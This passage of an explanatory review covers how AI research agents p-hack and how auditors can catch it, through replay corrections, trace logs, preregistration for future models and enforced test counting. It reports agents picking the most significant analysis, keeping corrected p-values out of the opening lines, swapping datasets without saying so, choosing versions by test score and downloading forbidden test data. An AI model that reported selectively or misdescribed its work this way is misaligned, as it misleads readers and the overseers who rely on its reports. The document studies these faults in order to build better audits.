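| Report the most negative result | 16% | 12% | 0.035 | 0.038 |
| Report the named analysis if it is negative and significant, otherwise the most negative alternative | 99% | 4.5% | 0.366 | 0.350 |

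The same p-value from the same analysis was fairly strong evidence under the first rule and almost none under the third, and nobody could tell from the report alone which rule had been used.

### Results with free-ranging agents

The researchers replayed Luna 640 times on each of the 99 simulated employment trials with no effect. They also took data from three published studies and made sure there was no real effect by reshuffling the treatment in two and inventing a treatment in the third. The table shows how often the agent's result was significant at the 5% level before and after correction.

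| Data with no effect | Datasets | Agent's p-value | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated employment programme | 99 | 98.0% | 5.1% |
| Workplace wellness programme | 34 | 100% | 8.8% |
| Financial information for mothers | 34 | 97.1% | 0% |
| Consumer survey | 34 | 94.1% | 8.8% |

The 5.1% figure is five datasets out of 99, so the underlying false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. The drop from 98% is still far too large to be due to chance.

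Luna chose its original analysis again in 10.1% of favourable replays but only 0.31% of unfavourable ones. Where the researchers could estimate a multiplier, the median was 19, which would turn a p-value of 0.01 into 0.19. In 19 of the 99 trials, no replay matched the original analysis, so the researchers could not estimate a multiplier and counted the result as not significant.

The correction also makes real effects harder to detect. The researchers simulated trials in which the programme raised employment after 12 months, then compared the corrected result with a test of that outcome chosen in advance. The table shows the share of trials in which each method gave a significant result.

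| Increase in employment | Test chosen in advance | Agent's analysis on new data | Agent's analysis after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.2 points | 78.8% | 67.9% | 49.5% |
| 9.6 points | 99.0% | 98.0% | 87.9% |

With the smaller effect, some of the loss comes from the agent choosing the wrong outcome. In 12 of the 99 trials, it reported an outcome that the programme did not affect. The corrected result was significant in 56.3% of the other trials.

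An agent could also explore the data from half of the participants and test its finding on the other half. A rough calculation from the table suggests that this would detect the smaller effect about 50% of the time and the larger one about 86% of the time, provided the agent picked the right outcome. The replay method did about as well, so its main advantage here is that the agent could use all the data to choose its analysis. The replay test requires the upper limit of a confidence interval for the corrected p-value to be below 0.05. Each trial used 240 replays, and using more would narrow the interval, which might increase the method's power.

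### Immigration and minimum wages

The researchers also applied the method to real data. In one case, they wrote to Luna posing as a researcher at a pro-immigration think tank who wanted the most compelling finding for a policy meeting. The data covered 154,921 people in 46 countries. Luna ran the same analysis on six questions about welfare and led with support for the unemployed because it had "the clearest negative estimate". Support was lower in countries with more immigrants (p = 0.0123).

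The replays used subsamples of 16 countries. Luna chose the same analysis in 79 of 500 favourable subsamples (15.8%) and 32 of 500 unfavourable ones (6.4%). The overall chance of choosing it was therefore

$$0.0123 \times 15.8\% + 0.9877 \times 6.4\% \approx 6.5\%,$$

which gives a multiplier of about 2.42. The p-value rose from 0.0123 to 0.0299, and the upper limit of its confidence interval was also below 0.05, so the result remained significant.

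The m-value of the same result was 0.23, which makes it look typical of the analyses agents produce for this question. But in the replays, Luna was more than twice as likely to choose this analysis when it gave a small p-value. So a p-value can overstate the evidence even when the result is typical of the available analyses.

The second case used a well-known survey of 410 fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and Pennsylvania, from before and after New Jersey raised its minimum wage. The researchers asked Luna for the most statistically compelling finding. Luna reported that the increase had raised employment, with a p-value of 0.025. The correction raised the p-value to 0.043, with an upper limit of 0.052, so the result was no longer significant by the researchers' test.

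In the replays, Luna chose each of four common employment measures at least twice as often when it gave the most significant result as when it did not. Luna also had a preference that did not depend on significance. It counted full-time-equivalent staff without managers 39% of the time even when another measure gave a smaller p-value. A stronger model reviewed the replays and judged 98.5% of the analyses methodologically sound.

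Claude Sonnet 5.5 behaved differently on the restaurant data. It repeated its original analysis about 90% of the time in both groups, for a multiplier of 1.00, and usually declined to lead with the most significant result. It sometimes recognised the famous study, but the multiplier was still about 1 when the researchers disguised the data. But the same model reported false findings in 74 of the 100 simulated trials, so an auditor who finds no selection of results in one task can't assume there will be none in another.

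### Why agents' own corrections are not enough

Agents sometimes correct their own p-values. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies the p-value by the number of tests. GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 tests in its analysis of the restaurant data and applied a related method, which raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. The replay method gave 0.053.

These corrections are valid only if the list of tests is fixed in advance and includes every analysis the agent might have reported. Sol counted only the tests it ran. In replays on subsamples, its count ranged from 6 to 194, and at least a quarter of the replays chose an analysis that was not among the original 26. The list was therefore incomplete, but correcting for the tests on it was already enough to make the finding look worthless. The replay method doesn't need a list because it only checks whether the agent chose the original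 analysis again.

The agents also put their corrections where readers could easily miss them. In the simulated trials with no effect, Sol, Sonnet and Opus applied some correction to nearly all their significant findings, and Luna did so for 58%. But they always returned the uncorrected p-value for the main finding. Only 7% to 25% of these reports, depending on the agent, gave the corrected value in the opening lines.

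### What the replay method assumes

The method relies on the agents to describe their analyses truthfully and match them correctly. If a replay wrongly reports a match, or the saved code doesn't do what the agent says, the correction will be wrong. For the restaurant data, the researchers had a stronger model check the matches. The method also assumes that each analysis comes with one fixed, valid way to calculate its p-value. It does not correct for an agent trying several kinds of standard error and keeping the one that gives the smallest p-value.

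Another assumption is that selection works in much the same way in the subsamples as in the full data. This can fail when the data contain a real effect on an outcome other than the one the agent reported. An effect with an average z-score of 3 among 2,000 participants has an average z-score of only about 0.95 among 200. In the full data, the agent would usually report the real effect, and would choose an outcome with no effect only if chance made it look even better. In the subsamples, the real effect would be hard to see, so the agent's choice of an outcome with no effect would depend less on luck. The estimated multiplier would then be too small, and more replays would not fix it.

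The subsamples also come from the dataset that led the agent to choose its analysis, so they may share whatever made that analysis attractive. Gunsilius and colleagues prove that this can change a selection probability by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{m}{2n}\log\frac{1}{\rho}},$$

where $m$ is the size of the subsample, $n$ the size of the full dataset and $\rho$ the chance of choosing the analysis. With subsamples of 200 from 2,000 participants and a 10% chance of selection, the limit is 34 percentage points, which is too loose to be reassuring. The immigration study is a harder case, because each subsample contained more than a third of the countries. At these sample sizes, the evidence that the method works comes mainly from the simulations.

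The agent must also choose the same analysis often enough for the auditor to measure that frequency. If only 1% of replays match, 1,000 replays will yield about ten matches. A vague prompt such as "find me something interesting" makes matches rarer because it allows so many different analyses. Replaying the agent is also slow. In some experiments, the agent took up to 157,000 times as long to choose an analysis as the saved code took to run. The restaurant study used 3,000 replays for a single p-value.

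The auditor must draw subsamples from independent units. These can be individual people, or whole countries if people in the same country resemble one another. The current method does not cover time series or neighbouring regions, where nearby observations are related.

Finally, whoever writes the prompt must do so before seeing the data and not change it afterward. Suppose a user reads the agent's first result, asks it to analyze a different outcome and publishes the second answer. The user's reaction to the first result affected which answer was published. An auditor can replay the agent but not the user, so the correction would miss this effect.

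## What a reader can check in a research report

To replay an agent, an auditor needs the agent, its prompt and its data. Most readers have only the finished report, which contains what the agent chose to include.

Suppose an agent tests ten independent outcomes and reports only the one with the smallest p-value, 0.01. If the treatment has no effect, each test has a 99% chance of giving a p-value above 0.01. The chance that at least one of the ten gives 0.01 or less is

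$$1 - 0.99^{10} \approx 0.096.$$

Correcting for ten tests raises the p-value from 0.01 to 0.096, which is weak evidence of an effect. A reader can't make this correction without knowing the number of tests, which the agent left out.

| Independent tests the agent ran | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.049 |
| 10 | 0.096 |
| 50 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.63 |

The corrected value stays below 0.05 only if the agent ran five tests or fewer, which is few for an AI agent. In Miao and colleagues' experiment, for example, each agent fitted 100 models before picking one to report.

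### When silence counts as bad news

Economists have studied a similar problem in markets where sellers know more about their products than buyers do. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued in 1981 that buyers should read a seller's silence as bad news. The argument assumes that sellers can withhold information but can't lie.

Suppose every company has tested its product and has a score, which is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. If buyers assumed that a silent company, one that doesn't publish its score, had the average score of 3, companies with a 4 or 5 would publish theirs. The remaining companies would have an average of 2, so those with a 3 would publish as well. By the same reasoning, companies with a 2 would then publish. Only companies with a 1 would have nothing to gain from publishing, so buyers should assume that a silent company scored 1.

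By the same reasoning, a reader who knows the agent ran ten tests can assume the nine missing p-values were at least 0.01.

The argument fails if buyers don't know whether a company has a score at all. Suppose half the companies never ran the test, and their products are average. If companies with a 1 or 2 stay silent, the average quality of all silent companies is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 3 + 0.1 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 2}{0.7} \approx 2.6.$$

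A company with a 1 or 2 now gains by staying silent, because buyers can't tell it apart from a company that never ran the test. Similarly, someone reading an agent's report can't tell whether the agent ran nine other tests and left them out, perhaps only to keep the report short, or never ran them. As in the Monty Hall problem, the reader needs to know the rule for choosing what they were shown.

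A reader who knows how the evidence was selected can sometimes learn more from it than from random evidence. In a 2021 paper on strategic sample selection, Alfredo Di Tillio, Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen compared the highest results from a larger hidden sample with the same number of results picked at random. If the reader knows the size of the hidden sample, selection can help or harm them, depending on the shape of the noise distribution.

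If the noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the highest of ten results is too high by 1.54 on average, but its standard deviation is only 0.59. A reader who knows there were ten results can subtract 1.54 and get a fairly precise estimate. If the noise is exponential, with mostly small errors and a few very large ones, the highest of ten has a standard deviation of 1.24, compared with 1 for a single result, so selection makes the evidence worse even for a reader who knows there were ten.

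An uninformed reader can't subtract the bias and so overestimates the effect in both cases. Seeing all ten results would also be better than seeing only the highest, because with bell-shaped noise their average has a standard deviation of only 0.32.

### Auditing with and without the logs

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025), Ziming Luo, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Nihar Shah measured how much an auditor loses by seeing only the report. They examined Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that run a whole machine-learning project and write a paper about it. They gave both systems an artificial task about sequences of coloured shapes and looked for four pitfalls.

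The first was choosing an unsuitable benchmark. The researchers offered 20 datasets of varying difficulty. Agent Laboratory picked from the first four on the list in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice, however the datasets were ordered. When The AI Scientist v2 named a dataset, it chose one from the easiest group 18% of the time, or 47% when the prompt included the best known score for each dataset.

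They also checked for data leakage, which occurs when a system uses test data during training. They gave 20% or 30% of the test examples wrong labels at random, so without leakage, test accuracy could hardly exceed 80% or 70%. Four of 20 runs of The AI Scientist v2 still reported between 97% and 100%. In those runs, the system had used a smaller or artificial dataset instead of the one provided, rather than training on the test data, and its papers didn't always mention the substitution. In *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents*, a short talk about the study, Kasirzadeh says the systems peeked at test data, but the study found no case of this.

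For the third pitfall, the researchers supplied two equally valid measures of accuracy and arranged the errors so that one measure looked better. Neither system consistently chose that measure. The order of the measures affected Agent Laboratory's choice, and with one order it reported only the first measure in all 20 runs. The AI Scientist v2 often replaced both with measures of its own.

The systems showed the clearest bias when choosing which result to report. The researchers showed each system five versions of a project, ranked by their results on training and validation data. They then reversed the test scores, so that the weakest version had the best one. A system that ignored test scores would have made the same choices as before.

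| System | Chose the strongest version, before → after | Chose the weakest version, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | 78.5% → 43.5% | 1% → 10% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | 82% → 31.5% | 0% → 49% |

Once a score has been used to help choose which version to report, it is no longer a fair test of that version, and a reader cannot tell from the paper that this happened.

For each pitfall, Luo and colleagues assembled 200 projects, half of which had the fault. They inserted some of the faults by hand. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had to decide which projects were faulty. Because half of them were, guessing would have been right half the time.

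| Pitfall | Accuracy with the paper alone | Accuracy with the paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable benchmark | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misused measure | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Reporting the best test result | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% |

The logs and code helped the auditor with every pitfall, but it still flagged 30% of the sound projects and missed 22% of the faulty ones. If one project in ten were faulty, fewer than a quarter of the auditor's warnings would be correct.

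Some developers accept the criticism. NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers* relays comments from *Science*, in which Samuel Schmidgall, who helped develop Agent Laboratory, called the core findings "worth taking seriously". He added that such systems come with disclaimers about the need for human oversight. The computer scientist Jeff Clune said he and his colleagues weren't advocating publishing the outputs as they are.

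Both systems and the auditor date from 2025, but newer agents also write papers that don't match their own records. In the benchmark *Into the Unknown* (2026), agents write a follow-up to a published scientific paper. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) describes 135 submissions from nine agents. GPT-6 Astra judged each submission together with its full working directory. Only 21 passed the integrity check, which includes whether the reported numbers match the recorded outputs and whether the described method matches the code. Missing a single criterion was enough to fail, so many of the failures may have been minor.

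### What different safeguards reveal

Several safeguards each give the reader different information beyond what is in the report. The table shows what each would add in the ten-test example.

| Safeguard | What the reader would learn |
|---|---|
| Preregistration | Which outcome the plan named |
| Complete trace log | That the agent ran ten tests, and what the other nine found |
| Links from claims to evidence | Which output file contains the p-value of 0.01 |
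| Software that counts every test | Whether 0.01 is low enough, given the tests before it |
| Independent attempts at falsification | Whether the effect survives other analyses or new data |

With links from claims to evidence, a reader could confirm that the reported p-value is genuine, but would need the complete log to see the other nine tests.

### Preregistration and unreleased models

In a preregistered study, researchers record their hypotheses, outcome measures, exclusion rules and analysis plan before collecting data. Readers can then compare the report with the plan. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, point out that this safeguard depends on the data not existing yet. A research agent often works with existing data, so it could run ten tests, write a plan that names the one with the best result, and then run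 that test again.

The same difficulty arises when researchers use a language model to measure something. Suppose a researcher asks a model to read food diaries and judge whether people ate less after a diet programme. If the first prompt shows no effect, the researcher can keep rewording it until an effect appears. An ordinary preregistration can't prevent this, because the researcher can try every prompt on the model before writing the plan.

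Thomas and colleagues propose that researchers finish their prompts on current models, then preregister the analysis and the rules for which future models are eligible. The researchers run the final analysis on the first eligible model released afterwards, so they can't have tuned the prompts to that model.

The researchers tested the idea on two questions with known answers. One was how many peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI. The answer should be none, because the reviews predate public language models. The other was how often people ate fewer calories on the second of two ordinary days, and the answer was half the time. The researchers tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models, and counted a false effect whenever the model's answer was at least 3 percentage points too high.

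Combinations that produced a false effect on one model failed to do so on the next model in 73.9% of cases for the reviews and 72.7% for the diaries. The researchers preregistered their own experiment in March 2026. Six of the seven combinations that had produced a false effect on the previous model failed to do so on Grok 4.20, the first eligible model after the preregistration.

About a quarter of the false effects therefore carried over. The protocol blocked at least 60% even when the researcher strategically chose which combination to preregister, and at least half when all eligible models came from one company. These percentages don't translate directly into false positive rates. With 100 pairs of diaries, for example, a result must reach 59% to be significant at the 5% level, but Thomas and colleagues counted anything at 53% or above as a false effect.

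The protocol also changes only the model, so it doesn't protect against a chance pattern the researcher has already noticed in the diaries.

### Tracing a claim through the logs

A reader can check an agent's plan against a trace log, which records what the agent did. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that saves every query, result and version of its code in a structured record. A separate audit agent can search this record, answer a scientist's questions about it and rerun analyses.

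The researchers took 50 claims from a project on variable stars, altered 25 of them to exaggerate the results, and asked an auditor running on GPT-5.6 Sol to find the altered ones. They scored it by F1, which combines the share of altered claims it found with the share of its warnings that were correct. A perfect score is 1. The auditor scored 0.965 with the full record but only 0.268 with the report alone, which is lower than the 0.67 it would have scored by flagging all 50 claims.

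Auditors did worse with records from two other systems, partly because the evidence was harder to find. One report had been altered to remove its warning that the researchers' agent had used the same validation data to choose and evaluate a model. All three auditors missed this because the evidence, though in the record, was scattered across separate experiments.

Queen and colleagues also inserted errors in a paper and gave eight people an hour to find them. The four with an audit agent found 3.5 of them on average, compared with 0.25 for the four with only the paper and code. With so few participants, the size of the advantage is very uncertain.

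The audit agent also found that, during one project, the research agent had downloaded test data it was supposed to avoid. The audit agent identified the round in which this happened, so the researchers could restore an earlier version, block the download and repeat the later work.

Most of these tests measure whether an auditor can spot a claim that contradicts the record. A report that gives only the best of ten statistical tests would pass such an audit, because the record does contain a p-value of 0.01. To detect the selection, the auditor has to look for results that the report doesn't mention. A log also doesn't contain the contents of papers the agent never opened, so an auditor would still need to sample those.

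### Missing records and mismatched claims

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, ask whether each claim still matches its evidence at the end of a project. For example, an agent may plan to add a component to an existing model but replace the whole model when it writes the code. If the report then attributes the improvement to the added component, the claim does not describe the experiment the agent ran.

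XCIENTIST keeps links between the sources behind an idea, the code that implements it and the experiments that test it. Its developers compared its records with those of three other systems on three computing tasks. Auditors marked each claim as supported, mismatched or impossible to verify. A language model with web access then searched longer for evidence about the claims marked impossible to verify.

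| System | Checks | Mismatches found at first | Impossible to verify at first | Mismatches among these after a longer search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCIENTIST | 362 | 3 | 26 | 1 |
| EvoScientist | 111 | 1 | 56 | 8 |
| InternAgent-1.5 | 111 | 6 | 65 | 10 |
| AI-Scientist-v2 | 122 | 7 | 51 | 16 |

XCIENTIST's main advantage was that auditors could check more of its claims. EvoScientist at first seemed to have almost no mismatches, but auditors could not initially verify half of its claims, and the longer search found eight mismatches among that half. When many records are missing, a low number of confirmed errors is therefore weak evidence that a report is accurate.

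The audit labels were not fully reliable either. Human reviewers checked 20 of them and kept 14. They changed five from "impossible to verify" to "supported" after finding further files, and one from "mismatched" to "supported" after reading the source differently. The systems also made different claims, so Wang and colleagues don't treat the percentages as estimates of how often each system would err in new projects.

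### Logs that are too long or start too late

Records of this kind quickly become too large for a person to read. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents wrote 936 studies and kept a ledger linking 1.92 million reported numbers to output files. At one second per number, reading the ledger would take more than three weeks without a break.

Trattner (2026), in *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*, proposes that researchers keep a short record of their decisions while they work. Journals already ask researchers to disclose that they used AI, but not which choices it influenced. A short record would be easier to read than a full log, but its writer chooses what to include, so readers would still need the log to check for omissions.

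Even a complete log covers only the runs someone chooses to share. Suppose a user runs an agent ten times on the same data and publishes the best report with its log. The log may be accurate and contain only one test, but the p-value needs the same correction as if one agent had run all ten tests.

Revising a prompt after seeing a result causes a problem for logs as well as for replays. If a user gives the revised prompt to a new agent, that agent's log will show the prompt but not the result that led to the revision.

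A company that hosts the agent could record every run on a dataset, including prompts and abandoned reports. This would show most of the history unless the user had tried the data elsewhere first.

### Software that counts every test

An agent's developer can also build the correction into the software that runs the tests. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (Sargsyan, 2025) describes a system in which the agent writes code to explore its data but doesn't decide whether a result is significant. The agent has to submit each hypothesis to a program that runs the test, calculates the current threshold and updates the error budget, so it can't get a decision without using up some of that budget.

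The program uses a method called LORD, which aims to limit the false discovery rate. The threshold for test number $t$ is

$$\alpha_t = \gamma_t W_0 + (\alpha - W_0)\sum_{j:\,\tau_j < t}\gamma_{t-\tau_j}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the target false discovery rate, $W_0$ is the starting budget and $\tau_1, \tau_2, \ldots$ are the positions of the earlier discoveries. The weights $\gamma_1, \gamma_2, \ldots$ add up to 1 and generally get smaller. The first term comes from the starting budget, and the second comes from the extra budget that the agent earns with each discovery.

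In Sargsyan's example, the target is 5% and the starting budget is 0.5%. The threshold for the first test is 0.00027. The first p-value, 0.00009, passes, which raises the threshold for the second test to 0.00247. The second p-value, 0.048, fails, although it would have passed an ordinary test at the 5% level.

In a simulation with 2,000 hypotheses, this system had a false discovery rate of about 1%, compared with 41% when every test used a threshold of 0.05. But its thresholds are very strict. With these weights, a p-value of 0.01 would fail even if it came from the agent's only test and the starting budget were the full 5%.

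The count is useful only if the agent hasn't seen the data for the final test. Sargsyan therefore built a sandbox in which the agent's code runs without access to the validation files. In his adversarial tests, the code couldn't read these files even when it had their exact location. The main program doesn't use the sandbox yet, though, and no sandbox can hide a public dataset that comes with a standard software library. A user could also restart the program with a new budget, and a reader who saw only the last run wouldn't know.

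### Trying to prove the report wrong

A reader who doesn't know how an agent reached a claim can still learn something about the claim by testing it again. Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, argue that an agent should try to break its own conclusion before anyone publishes it. They also want journals to require data and code that reviewers can run, so that a reviewer's agent can look for analyses in which the result disappears. Agents can do these checks with little effort, which removes one of the usual reasons for skipping them.

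In an experiment designed to show why this is necessary, two agents analyzed the same US health survey. One had to find evidence that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other had to find no association. Both succeeded using defensible methods.

| Agent's goal | Change in depression score per 10 nmol/L of vitamin D | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an association | −0.045 | −0.068 to −0.023 | 0.0006 |
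| Find no association | +0.005 | −0.050 to +0.060 | 0.855 |

The two results conflict less than they appear to from their p-values. The second interval is much wider and includes the first agent's estimate, so the second analysis doesn't rule out the association the first one found. A reviewer who treated every nonsignificant result as a refutation could reject almost any claim by choosing an imprecise method. An attempt to falsify a claim therefore needs its own plan, with enough data to detect the claimed effect.

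Reanalysing the same data also can't remove a chance pattern. Fa and Culjak make a similar point about POPPER, which so far tests hypotheses only against existing databases. They want agents to design new experiments that could distinguish between competing explanations. In the ten-test example, repeating the chosen test on new patients would give an ordinary p-value, and the reader wouldn't need to know about the other nine tests.

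### Auditors with the same blind spots

Many of these safeguards rely on one AI system to check another. If two auditors each miss 20% of errors and their mistakes are independent, only 4% of errors will get past both. If they miss the same errors, the second auditor catches nothing new, even though the reader may trust the report more because of it.

Agents catch some of their own errors. In the experiment that Maier describes, 20 of the 62 agents in the first laboratory publicly corrected their own claims before publication. But agents may also judge their own work too leniently. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese article from *Nature*'s publisher, covers a study by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues. They gave a system based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers, then asked the papers' authors to grade its work, which received 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6.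 The system had settled on a hypothesis too early, and its review of its own work was too lenient.

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) likewise concludes that a single automated paper reviewer can't be trusted on its own and that reviewers with access to the underlying files find more failures. Using a model from another company may help, but different models can learn the same mistakes from similar training data.

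To find out what an auditor misses, researchers need correct answers that didn't come from a language model. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) uses tests written by scientists to check code, reruns the code to check results, and inserts known faults to check data. Rerunning the code is the simplest of these methods, but it can't detect selective reporting. If an agent runs ten tests and reports only the best one, with a p-value of 0.01, rerunning the code for that test will give 0.01 again and won't reveal the other nine.
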